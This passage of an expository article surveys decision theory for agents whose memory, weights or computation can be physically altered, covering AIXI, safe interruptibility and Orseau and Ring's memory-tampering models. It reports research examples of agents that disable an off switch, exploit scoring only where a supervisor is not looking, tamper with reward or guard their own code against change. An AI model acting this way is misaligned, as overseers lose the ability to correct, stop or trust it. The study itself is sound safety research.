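# Agents whose reasoning hardware can be physically tampered with

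## Agents that run on physical machines

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and responds with actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a language model that edits a company's code. Real agents reason by doing arithmetic on a processor, using numbers held in memory chips. A stray particle, a failing component, an intruder or the agent itself can alter the arithmetic or the numbers. The agent may then observe nothing unusual, because the change did not come through its sensors. Most theory about how an agent should choose its actions leaves out this possibility and assumes that nothing in the world can alter the agent's reasoning.

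The problem involves both computer engineering, which studies failure rates and repairs, and decision theory, where it is unclear how an agent should weigh its options when its own reasoning can break.

### Where the parts of an agent sit

An agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. In a modern AI system, a neural network supplies that rule, and the network's weights are the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Large language models have billions of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, according to *Framing LLM Inference*.

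A model's weights are stored as a file on disk. Before the model can run, a host computer reads them into its main memory and then, as *Oneiros* (2025) describes, moves them into the fast memory attached to a graphics processor (GPU). AI chips copy the weights in chunks from the fast memory into a small working store, feed them to a multiplication unit, and write the results back. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) per step. In a worked problem in How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, a 200-billion-weight model is split across 32 of Google's AI chips, and each chip moves 12.5 gigabytes of weights per step, in about ten milliseconds. A wrong number in the fast memory would enter the calculation again at every step.

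The same memory holds a record of the current task. For each token it has read or written, the model stores a pair of vectors per layer, called a key and a value, so that it need not reprocess the whole text each time. This key-value cache is the nearest thing a language model has to short-term memory. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains that the cache has to sit in GPU memory, grows with every token, and shares the chip with the caches of many other requests. The policy is therefore what results when particular hardware runs the weights on a particular cache and input, rather than the weights file alone. A change to any of these changes the policy for as long as the change lasts.

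Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy to earn more reward, a number that scores how well the agent did. *ROSE* (2026) describes the training loop for a language-model agent. At each turn, the agent observes the current state and samples an action from its policy, and the environment changes and returns feedback. When the task ends, a separate program assigns the reward. Training then updates the weights and sends the new ones to the machines that run the agent.

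The parts of a training system can run on separate machines. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which a small group of machines held and updated the weights, a larger group ran copies of the model, and separate services, reached over a network, computed the reward. Training on coding tasks can involve further separation. *Sandman* (2026) describes training in which the agent works in one sandbox, a sealed-off software environment. When the agent stops, the trainer applies its edits in a second sandbox and runs the tests there, and the test results become the reward. In systems like these, the agent need never see its reward, which exists on another machine and affects the agent only through changes to its weights.

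Expected utility is harder to locate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines it as a probability-weighted average of how good an act's possible outcomes would be:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \text{ if } A)\; U(A \,\&\, S_i)$$

Here A is the act, the S_i are the ways the world might turn out, and U measures the value of each combination. Suppose a student values passing at 10, studying lowers utility by 1, and studying raises the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.9. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8, against 5 for not studying. Idealised agents in the theoretical literature calculate this quantity by definition, but a language model has no dedicated memory cell for it. If the model compares its options at all, it does so in the text it writes and the intermediate numbers behind that text, which pass through the same memory and multiplication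 units as the rest of its computation.

### The player and the robot

Introductions to the theory usually start with two characters from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about his own brain, and can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging.

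Emmy is a robot who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no separate function to feed inputs into, because the environment contains her and her decisions are facts about it.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic because they stand outside their world and interact with it only in fixed ways. Emmy is an embedded agent. Such agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their world and so cannot hold a full model of it, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these features are entangled. The parts matter most for hardware interference, because an agent made of parts can malfunction, unlike an indivisible one. The lack of well-defined channels also matters, because if the world can write directly to Emmy's memory, no list of her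 sensors covers every way the world can affect her.

The leading theories of rational agency are dualist, meaning they treat the agent as separate from its environment. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, plans over all computable environments weighted by simplicity. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes its policy as "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already observed that real agents depend on their environment for resources and are vulnerable to spying, manipulation and damage by it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) formalised the embedded case using an environment whose hidden state contains information about the agent that the agent cannot access. A failed memory cell would be an example of such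 information.

Dualism is still a useful approximation. Orseau and Ring (2012) criticise it in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* but grant that it has been a successful working hypothesis. They warn that an agent may tend toward very risky behaviour if it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its computing device or memory. For example, a robot that assumes its memory cannot be altered has no reason to avoid a room where radiation will corrupt that memory.

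### Interference and deception

Hardware interference is a change to an agent's memory, weights, computation or output that does not reach the agent as an observation. It differs from deception, in which the agent receives a false observation that it can weigh against others. Suppose a program controls the heating of a greenhouse using three thermometers, and someone warms one of them with a hair dryer. The program can compare that reading with the other two and discount it. Now suppose that someone instead rewrites the stored readings so that all three agree on the wrong temperature, or that a fault makes the comparison return "equal" whatever the numbers are. More checking may not help, because the checks rely on the same altered memory or computation.

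Orseau and Ring build this difference into a formal model in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper to their work on embedding. An ordinary idealised agent picks the action with the highest expected utility given its history of actions and observations. Their model keeps that calculation but lets the environment write the history. The agent then reasons without error from a record that may be false, much as people rely on their memories and seldom suspect that someone has edited them.

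The line between deception and interference is not always sharp. If a language-model agent reads a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it, that is deception, because the text came in as input. If an intruder wrote equivalent content straight into the model's cache, that would be interference, though the agent might behave identically in both cases. An embedded agent in the strict sense has no well-defined channels, so for it the line has no exact location. In engineered systems the line is clear enough to use, because the designers know which route is the input.

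### What changes, and who changes it

Interference can strike at several places, and its effects last for very different lengths of time.

| Target | What a change alters | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The response to potentially any later input | Until someone reloads a sound copy |
| Working memory | What the agent has on record about the current task | Usually until the task ends |
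| Computation | One result, or many if the part is defective | Often an instant, but later steps may build on the error |
| Output | The action that reaches the world, after sound reasoning | That action and its consequences |
| Reward process | What training teaches | As long as the resulting weights stay in use |

The location of a fault in a large system matters as much as its type. In an arrangement like Mellum 2's, an error in the master weights would spread to every copy at the next update. The same error in one machine's copy would disappear at that update, when the machine receives new weights and recomputes its cache. By then, however, the trainer might already have learned from the faulty output.

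Faults in computation are also hard to detect because healthy machines can disagree. The Mellum 2 developers found that two copies of the model with identical weights could give different probabilities for the same token, mainly because the network sometimes sent the token through different internal components, and partly because of rounding. Their trainer ignored any token for which the ratio of the two probabilities fell outside the range 0.5 to 5. They built this filter to keep training stable, but anyone looking for real faults has to distinguish them from these ordinary differences.

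The reward process belongs in the table even when it runs on a different machine, because it shapes the weights. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning assumes secure feedback, meaning that the learner receives the true reward. It proposes a model without that assumption for cases where an agent can corrupt its human supervisors or the program that scores it. This has since become a practical concern. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, reports that training environments where an agent can execute code expose the reward to leaked solutions and manipulated tests. The model's developers hardened their scoring program in response.

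Orseau and Ring distinguish accidental changes, such as amnesia after a car crash, from adversarial modification, in which one agent alters another's memory for its own purposes. A classification of causes also needs to include the agent itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study agents that can rewrite their own inputs through a "delusion box" and whose code is stored in the environment, which can read and write it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) aims to protect an agent's "compute core" from intentional and unintentional tampering.

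The same physical fault can come from an accident, an attacker or the agent itself. For example, a cosmic ray can cause a bit flip, the change of one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or back. An attacker can cause the same flip using Rowhammer, an effect in which repeated access to one row of memory cells disturbs neighbouring rows. The origin affects which bit is likely to flip. Cosmic rays hit bits regardless of their importance, while an attacker looks for the bits that do the most harm when flipped. An agent that engages in reward tampering (changing the process that computes its reward instead of doing the task) targets whatever raises its score. Failure rates measured on accidents are therefore a poor guide to failure rates under attack or reward tampering.

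### Evidence and causes

The formula for expected utility does not specify how to interpret "the probability of S if A". The two main schools of decision theory interpret it differently, and the difference becomes awkward when the agent's own hardware may be unreliable.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act using the ordinary conditional probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act. It therefore rates an act by how strongly performing it indicates good outcomes.

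Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an act by how likely the outcome would be as a result of it, and disregards anything the act merely indicates. As Kment puts it in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, an option's worth then depends on the agent's beliefs about its causal connections to outcomes.

Evidential and causal decision theory agree in most decisions but disagree in the Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, a standard example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two isolated players each do better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. Each also knows that the other thinks exactly as they do. Evidential theory recommends cooperating because it is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too, while causal theory recommends refusing because cooperating does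 not cause the twin to cooperate.

The possibility of hardware damage can also make evidential and causal reasoning disagree within a single agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is confident it almost always takes the left path, and that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right is then evidence of damage. The agent would count this against going right if it reasoned evidentially, but not if it reasoned causally, because going right does not cause the damage.

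### Four views and what divides them

The literature contains four views of hardware interference. The first is that interference is part of the environment, so an ordinary dualistic agent can learn to predict and avoid it like any other hazard. The second is that the world computes the agent and can rewrite it, so theory must describe the agent's program as part of that world from the outset. The third is that an agent should doubt its own reasoning, treating signs of a malfunction as evidence about how far to trust its conclusions and becoming less confident or more cautious accordingly. Engineers more often hold a fourth view, that the hardware should be made reliable with error correction, duplicated calculations and physical security, so that the agent seldom has to consider interference.

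These views are partly compatible, and an operator could build reliable hardware while also wanting a cautious agent. They come apart over five questions:

- How few changed bits alter what a model does? If it takes thousands of random errors, ordinary engineering may be enough; if a handful of chosen ones will do, rare faults matter a great deal.
- Do hardware protections hold against a deliberate attacker, or only against the accidents their designers had in mind?
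- Can a system notice changes to its own computation, given that the noticing runs on the same hardware?
- How should an agent compare actions when its hardware may already have failed, and when an unusual choice may itself be a sign of failure?
- When does an agent have reason to tamper with its own reward, so that the interference comes from the very system the protections were meant to serve?

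## The view that interference is part of the environment

On the view that interference is part of the environment, whatever happens between an agent's choice and its next observation counts as the environment's response to that choice. This includes hardware faults. Suppose a robot's controller sends the command "turn left", and a worn motor turns the wheels right one time in ten. A slippery floor could produce the same pattern. In either case, the controller can learn how often the command fails and plan around the failures without identifying the cause.

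This view has considerable advantages. A dualistic agent that can learn any regularity in the world can also learn the regularities in its own faults, with no new theory. It is also clear that such an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected reward. The alternatives lose some of these advantages. In Orseau and Ring's most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Their own alternative, joint AIXI, departs less from dualism and predicts its actions along with its observations. But if an adversary picks the actions, it can fail to learn a world that merely repeats each action back.

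### The AIXI formula

AIXI is the most general dualistic agent, and its formula shows exactly what the separation assumes. Combining the definitions in Wyeth and Hutter, the action AIXI takes at step t is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each p is a program that describes one possible world. The universal computer U runs p on the agent's actions a and outputs percepts e, each consisting of an observation and a reward r. The last sum covers every program that outputs those percepts when given those actions, so it excludes programs that contradict what AIXI has already seen. Each program has weight 2^−ℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program has weight 1/1024 and an 11-bit program has weight 1/2048.

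The bracket (r_t + … + r_m) is the total reward from now until the last step m that AIXI plans for. The alternating sums and maxima form a tree of possible futures. At each sum AIXI averages over the percepts it might receive, and at each maximum it picks the best action given what it would know by then. The outermost arg max returns the first action of the best plan. No real computer can carry out this calculation, so AIXI is a standard of comparison rather than a design.

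Three parts of the formula rule out anything overwriting the policy. First, the actions are an input to U. A program can therefore ignore an action or respond to it in an unusual way, which is how AIXI can learn about a worn motor, but no program can change which action AIXI picks. Second, each later maximum assumes that AIXI will still be there at that step and will choose correctly. Third, the formula treats the record of past actions and percepts as accurate.

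### An override worth removing

Suppose a risky act gives a reward of 10, but half the time something overrides it and the reward is 0. A safe act always gives 6. An agent that models the override values the risky act at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so it chooses the safe act and gets 6. An agent that ignores the override compares 10 with 6, chooses the risky act, and averages 5.

Suppose the agent can remove the override beforehand, but doing so lowers its payoff by 1. The agent that models the override removes it and gets 10 − 1 = 9. It would accept a reduction of up to 4. The agent that ignores the override accepts no reduction, because it expects 10 whether or not the override is removed.

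Which agent is better depends on what the override is. If it is a human stopping a dangerous machine, the designers want an agent that leaves the override alone, even if that agent earns less. If it is an overheating processor, paying 1 to fix it is sensible maintenance, and an agent that ignores it will keep losing money. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so an agent that looks only at payoffs cannot tell the two cases apart.

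Game theory has had a related idea since 1975, when the economist Reinhard Selten proposed testing strategies against small mistakes, as if a player's hand might tremble. Say two players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose A by mistake, A is the better choice, so Selten's test rules out the equilibrium at B. The mistakes in his theory affect only the move, while the reasoning behind it stays perfect. They also occur independently at each decision, and their probability shrinks towards zero. Hardware faults often have neither of these last two properties, and a defective component can spoil a thousand decisions in the same way.

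### Actions that something else modifies

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, built a general model of overrides. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. To this they add one function,

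$$P_A(a\mid \pi, s)$$

which is the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, this equals π(a | s). They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. In the worked example, P_A turns an intended risky act into a worthless one half the time.

Because P_A depends on the whole policy, not just the chosen action, the model can describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activations before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt also list defective actuators, errors from compressing a policy to fit limited hardware, and physical damage. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model to make clear what the agent knows. In this version, the agent's decision affects the next state only through a separate chance variable, and the agent sees the state, but not the modification, before it chooses.

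Learning algorithms that agree in ordinary problems come apart here. Q-learning, one of the oldest, estimates the value Q of each action in each state by the rule

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

An action is worth its immediate reward R plus the value of the best action in the next state s′, discounted by γ. This rule does not include P_A. Overrides change how often each action happens but not what it is worth once it happens, so Q-learning eventually learns the policy that would be best without overrides. Langlois and Everitt proved this for any modification, provided that every action still happens infinitely often in every state.

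A related algorithm, Sarsa, replaces "the best next action" with an actual next action. If the agent can be overridden, "actual next action" could mean either the action the agent would choose or the one that happens.

| Algorithm | How it values what comes next | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best available next action | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | By a next action drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores them |
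| Empirical Sarsa | By the next action that really happened | Anticipates later overrides, ignores one on the current action |
| Evolution strategies | By the total reward of the whole policy | Accounts for all of them |

The difference depends on the quantity the algorithm tries to optimise, not on whether it learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about a different one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, but it behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy.

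In the worked example, Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa would take the risk, and only an evolution strategy would avoid it. If the agent first had to walk to the place where the override happens, Empirical Sarsa would also stay away, because the override would then come after the agent's decision to go there.

Algorithms that account for overrides can avoid them in two ways. They can steer towards situations where overrides are weaker, for example by disabling an off switch. They can also change the policy so that it does not trigger the override, for example by producing a network that looks harmless when someone inspects it. Empirical Sarsa encourages only the first, while evolution strategies encourage both.

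### What the algorithms did in tests

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in a small environment with a supervisor. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. It can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the scoring, for a reward of 1 in simulation or 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters the real task, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

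The algorithms settled on the same policies in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs. No algorithm learned the policy in the last row, which is included for comparison.

| Policy | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
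| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy scored highest by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because the supervisor catches them every time and so learns that the scoring is flawed.

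Two further tests used grid worlds in which the agent walks to a goal. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the path gives a small reward but makes most later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. None of the four both left the switch alone and avoided the whisky, because each either accounts for overrides in both tests or ignores them in both.

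A designer can get both right by choosing which action the learner records. Q-learning ignores the override if the record shows the action that was executed. If the record shows the action the agent intended, Q-learning treats the randomness after the whisky as a property of the world and learns to avoid the bottle. So an engineer could log intended actions where the interference is damage and executed actions where it is a human's intervention. This works only if the modification depends solely on the agent's choice in the current state. It fails for the supervisor in the simulation test, whose decision about the real task depends on what the policy would do elsewhere.

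### Interruptions that leave no lesson

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) had already studied the case where the designers want the agent to ignore the override. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 1 for bringing in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human has to shut it down and carry it in. A robot that treats these shutdowns as part of its task learns to stay indoors, although its owners care more about the boxes outside.

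Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, so that it looks as if the robot itself decided to stop. After a history h, the policy the robot actually follows is

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

Here I(h) is the strength of the call for an interruption, from 0 to 1; θ_t is the chance that a call takes effect; and π^INT is the policy that takes over, such as one that backs away from a cliff. An agent is safely interruptible if, as θ_t rises to 1, it still comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. θ_t has to stay below 1 early on, because an agent that is always stopped at the same place never finds out what lies beyond that place.

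Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not, though a small change to Sarsa's update fixes this. AIXI does not explore enough to guarantee good behaviour in the long run, so they used a different idealised agent, which can learn any deterministic computable environment, and showed that it too can be safely interruptible. Their proof lets θ_t, the probability that pressing the stop button works, grow as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, a press would still fail about one time in fourteen after a million steps.

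This only partly carries over to hardware. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if an accident can destroy the machine. Scheduled interruptions are also a problem. A robot that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night should put down what it is carrying beforehand, but an agent that expects no further interruptions has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

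### The anvil objection

Bensinger (2014) argued in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it, because it has no way to represent what the anvil would do. AIXI could learn a great deal about its camera and motors, but it would always expect its future actions to follow from its memories by correct reasoning, even if the computer doing that reasoning were destroyed. If all its experience came from a laboratory, it would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory afterwards.

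Much of the essay is a dialogue with an imagined defender of AIXI, who proposes training it. The programmers could lower the reward a little whenever AIXI lifts the anvil, or let it discover that a magnet near a certain fuse slows its right arm. Bensinger replies that AIXI would then learn what the programmers think is dangerous rather than what is dangerous. It would also notice that punishments come only when a human hand is near the button, and might test whether cliffs are harmless when nobody is there.

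Some readers of Bensinger's essay thought it held AIXI to an unfair standard. One remarked that such mistakes would have maimed or killed his own children long ago if their parents had not watched them. Another imagined AIXI running on machines in several places. If it lost one, it would find that it could no longer see or act there, and after a few such losses it might work out what losing all of them would mean. Bensinger conceded that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI could start without a conception of death and later acquire one.

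*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that the mathematics of AIXI already contains a way to represent death. Some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing percepts, so the probabilities it assigns to its next percept can add up to less than 1. If it gives "light" a probability of 0.5 and "dark" 0.3, the missing 0.2 is the probability that no percept comes. The paper interprets this shortfall as the probability of death. It proves that an agent which maximises expected reward treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of zero.

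If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome because its value is fixed at zero, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, death becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks it. Subtracting a constant would not normally change an agent's preferences, but here it lowers the value of every outcome except death.

Martin and colleagues also proved that survival makes AIXI overconfident. Suppose it starts out giving equal probability to a world that kills it with probability 0.1 at every step and an otherwise identical world that is safe. If it is still running after 20 steps, which had a probability of only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 in the dangerous world, its belief in that world falls to about 11%. Only its own death could correct this belief, and it cannot learn from that. If AIXI avoids the danger, its survival is not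 evidence about the danger, and it may go on believing that a cliff is fatal.

So AIXI can represent its own death, contrary to the strongest version of the anvil objection, but it may not expect an anvil to kill it. *The Problem with AIXI* considers programs that halt and argues that they are too complicated, because after a long life without interruption, a program that carries on as before is shorter than one that halts when an anvil falls. Martin and colleagues' result on survival supports the same conclusion. AIXI would need evidence about anvils from experiences that do not kill it, which careful training might supply.

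Nate Soares, another critic, objected with a game that Wyeth (2025) discusses in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. An agent can take one prize from a box, or use heavy computation to crack the box and take all ten. A thermometer triggers the destruction of the prizes if the agent's hardware gets hot. Soares argued that AIXI could not foresee this because it does not regard itself as running on hardware. Wyeth thinks the example is weak because any approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations can learn which ones are followed by heat, just as it learns the effects of its other actions.

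Wyeth accepts a different version of the criticism. A robot cleaning up a nuclear site might enter rooms where radiation flips bits and makes it misbehave. If plain AIXI controlled the robot, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. If it meant to lift some debris but opened a valve instead, its record would show that it opened a valve and caused a spill, so it would decide not to open valves.

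Wyeth and Hutter's "Hardened AIXI" recalculates at every step what it would have chosen in the past. It finds that it would have lifted the debris, so it learns that choosing to lift debris in that room leads to a spill, and it stays out of the room. This is the same remedy as logging intended actions for Q-learning, except that the agent reconstructs the log itself.

### When the planning itself changes

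All of these repairs work on faults that occur after the agent has made a sound decision. In the agent that values the risky act at 5 and the safe act at 6, a single bit flip can change the 5 (0101 in binary) to 13 (1101), and the agent then chooses the risky act. Comparing intended with executed actions would not detect this fault, because the agent did what it intended.

Recalculation exposes an error only if the fault was temporary. If a stray particle disturbed one calculation, repeating it gives a different answer. If the fault is permanent, a physical version of hardened AIXI may get the same wrong answer twice and conclude that nothing is wrong. These models also do not cover the case in which a choice is itself a symptom of damage, as in Demski and Garrabrant's story of the cosmic ray.

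The modified-action model can still describe such faults from outside, because P_A may depend on the policy's internal structure. An engineer could flip random bits in thousands of candidate networks and keep the ones that still perform well, even if none of them has a model of the damage. But the computer that selects the networks must work correctly, and an agent that learns by itself has no such computer to rely on. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the learner carries out every update correctly.

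Another option is to drop the assumption that the agent will choose correctly in future. Wyeth describes an agent that treats its later actions as uncertain and plans only the current one. In Wyeth's example, the agent wants to reach another island and swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If it does not trust itself to swim, it may never jump in, and so never find out that it would have swum. An agent that plans its whole route, as AIXI does, does not have this problem, but it also cannot foresee that radiation will change what it does. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent that trusts itself enough behaves nearly optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

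## The view that the world computes the agent and can rewrite it

AIXI reasons outside the world, using an accurate record and making no errors. In four papers from 2011 and 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed these assumptions one at a time. They moved the agent's code into the world, then its memory, and finally the machine that runs it. In the last paper, the agent is part of the world's data, and a bit flip in the agent is an ordinary event in the world.

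This approach can describe faults that change the planning itself, which the repairs to AIXI cannot handle. But it makes familiar ideas, such as optimal behaviour or even an action, harder to define.

### Code that the world can read

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, started with the code. They split the agent into a program text, which is part of the world, and an imaginary executor, which runs the text instantly however long the computation. At each step the code outputs an action a together with the code c that will run at the next step. After a history h, the value of this pair is

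$$v(h,\langle a,c\rangle)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\big[w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\big]$$

Here ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to observation o, h′ is the history with a and o added, u is the utility of that history, and w discounts distant utility. The formula differs from AIXI in the last term, where AIXI has a maximum. In this formula, c(h′) is whatever the new code would do, good or bad, and the present code evaluates the result with its present utility function.

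An agent that plans in this way has no reason to make itself worse. If a crude program would earn the most, the agent can take the same actions without becoming crude. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded more generally, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function.

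Orseau and Ring then let the world read the agent's code. They illustrate the danger with the Simpleton Gambit, in which a scientist you trust completely offers you eternal happiness in return for an operation that will leave you as intelligent as a stone. In the model, the operation replaces the agent's code with a program that always outputs action 0. Because the world can read the code, it can distinguish an agent that runs this program from one that only imitates it.

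Suppose an agent seeks reward, which ranges from 0 to 1 per step, and plans m steps ahead. It assigns probability p to the offer being genuine, and if it refuses a genuine offer, it keeps earning r̄ per step. Accepting is worth at least mp, while refusing is worth at most m(1 − p) + m r̄ p, even if every other possible world pays the maximum. The agent therefore accepts once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is two-thirds when r̄ is 0.5 and about 91% when r̄ is 0.9.

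Other agents want other things, so the world has to tempt each one with something different.

| Agent | What it values | Response to the gambit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Accepts once it is confident enough in the offer |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a set goal, preferably soon | Accepts for some goals, after other routes have failed |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation | Unclear, because it would learn to predict well anyway |
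| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | Accepts once nothing else would teach it much |
| Survival | Keeping its original code | Always refuses |

Orseau and Ring argue for these conclusions but do not prove them. An agent that accepts a genuine offer makes no mistake by its own standard. It satisfies both of Everitt and colleagues' conditions and gets what it values. Its designers would be less satisfied, because they presumably wanted it to do some work.

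The gambit also makes the usual test of a learning agent unreliable. The test compares the agent's choices with those of an agent that knows the true world and has the same history. A learner could pass by becoming a simpleton on the first step, because the informed agent, having to follow the same history, would also become a simpleton and make the same choices from then on. Orseau and Ring looked for a better definition of optimality but found none without problems.

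A designer might instead require the agent to prove that a modification is good before making it. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents of this kind using a model similar to Orseau and Ring's. Such an agent needs a logical system with enough power to reason about itself that it can approve obviously good changes. But a system with too much of this power is inconsistent, and can therefore prove that a disastrous change is safe.

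Proof requirements and foresight only help with changes that the agent chooses. They do nothing about a bit flip.

### Code that the world can rewrite

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the agent propose its next code, but the world determines which code runs. The sum in the value formula then covers codes as well as observations, so the agent can account for the chance that something will rewrite it. A robot using this formula could stay out of a radioactive room without any special fix, because it considers worlds in which radiation changes its code.

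An agent whose code the world can rewrite is mortal, and threats can control it as effectively as bribes. Ring and Orseau imagine a survival agent in a world that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it chooses action 0, then restores the code. Once the agent considers this world likely enough, it never chooses action 0 again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless or useful.

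Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent that can also fake its reward signal behaves exactly like a survival agent. A knowledge-seeking agent protects its code too, but survival alone does not achieve its goal, because it could survive indefinitely without learning anything.

### Counterfeit memories

The code in these models still reads a true history. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, the world writes the history, and Orseau and Ring ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could tell that its memory was false.

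An agent could sometimes detect tampering by recalculating what it would have done at each step it remembers and comparing the result with its record. If the actions differ, Orseau and Ring conclude that the record is counterfeit. Hardened AIXI concludes from the same comparison that the record is right and that something changed the action after the agent computed it. The mismatch alone does not show which conclusion is correct.

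The world can alter an agent's memory without creating a mismatch between the recorded actions and those the agent would have taken. Orseau and Ring describe a world that lets the agent act normally for a number of steps, deletes the second half of those steps from its memory, changes the last remaining observation, and continues from there. The world can repeat this indefinitely without the agent ever noticing.

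Orseau and Ring next give the agent a reliable clock, which would reveal the missing steps. The prediction-seeking agent is still easy to fool. In a world that always shows 0, or one that always shows 1, it soon predicts perfectly, and from then on a program can compute its actions. A forger can therefore write a complete and convincing history for each world and swap one history for the other at every step. Reward-seeking agents have the same weakness, because in some worlds they stop exploring and settle into a computable routine.

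Orseau and Ring argue that no world can fool the knowledge-seeking agent more than a finite number of times, because no world can keep predicting what the agent will do. They admit that their argument doesn't rule out a forger that turns a real history into a false one without predicting anything. If they are right, the agent that would give up its intelligence for new data is also the hardest to deceive.

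Encryption is not a general solution, because an agent can encrypt its memory only if the world gives it a way to write to it, and some worlds do not.

Memory tampering can also make random actions useful. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the world keeps resetting its memory to the same state. The world records the action the agent takes on the second step and afterwards gives a reward of 1 only when the agent takes the other action. A deterministic agent with the same memory always takes the same action, so it never gets the reward. An agent that flips a coin gets an average reward of 0.5 per step. AIXI is deterministic, so no amount of computing power would help it here.

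What should an agent believe if it knows that its memory may be false? It cannot even be sure how long it has been running. Orseau and Ring first consider an agent that only watches, and give its present memory m the probability

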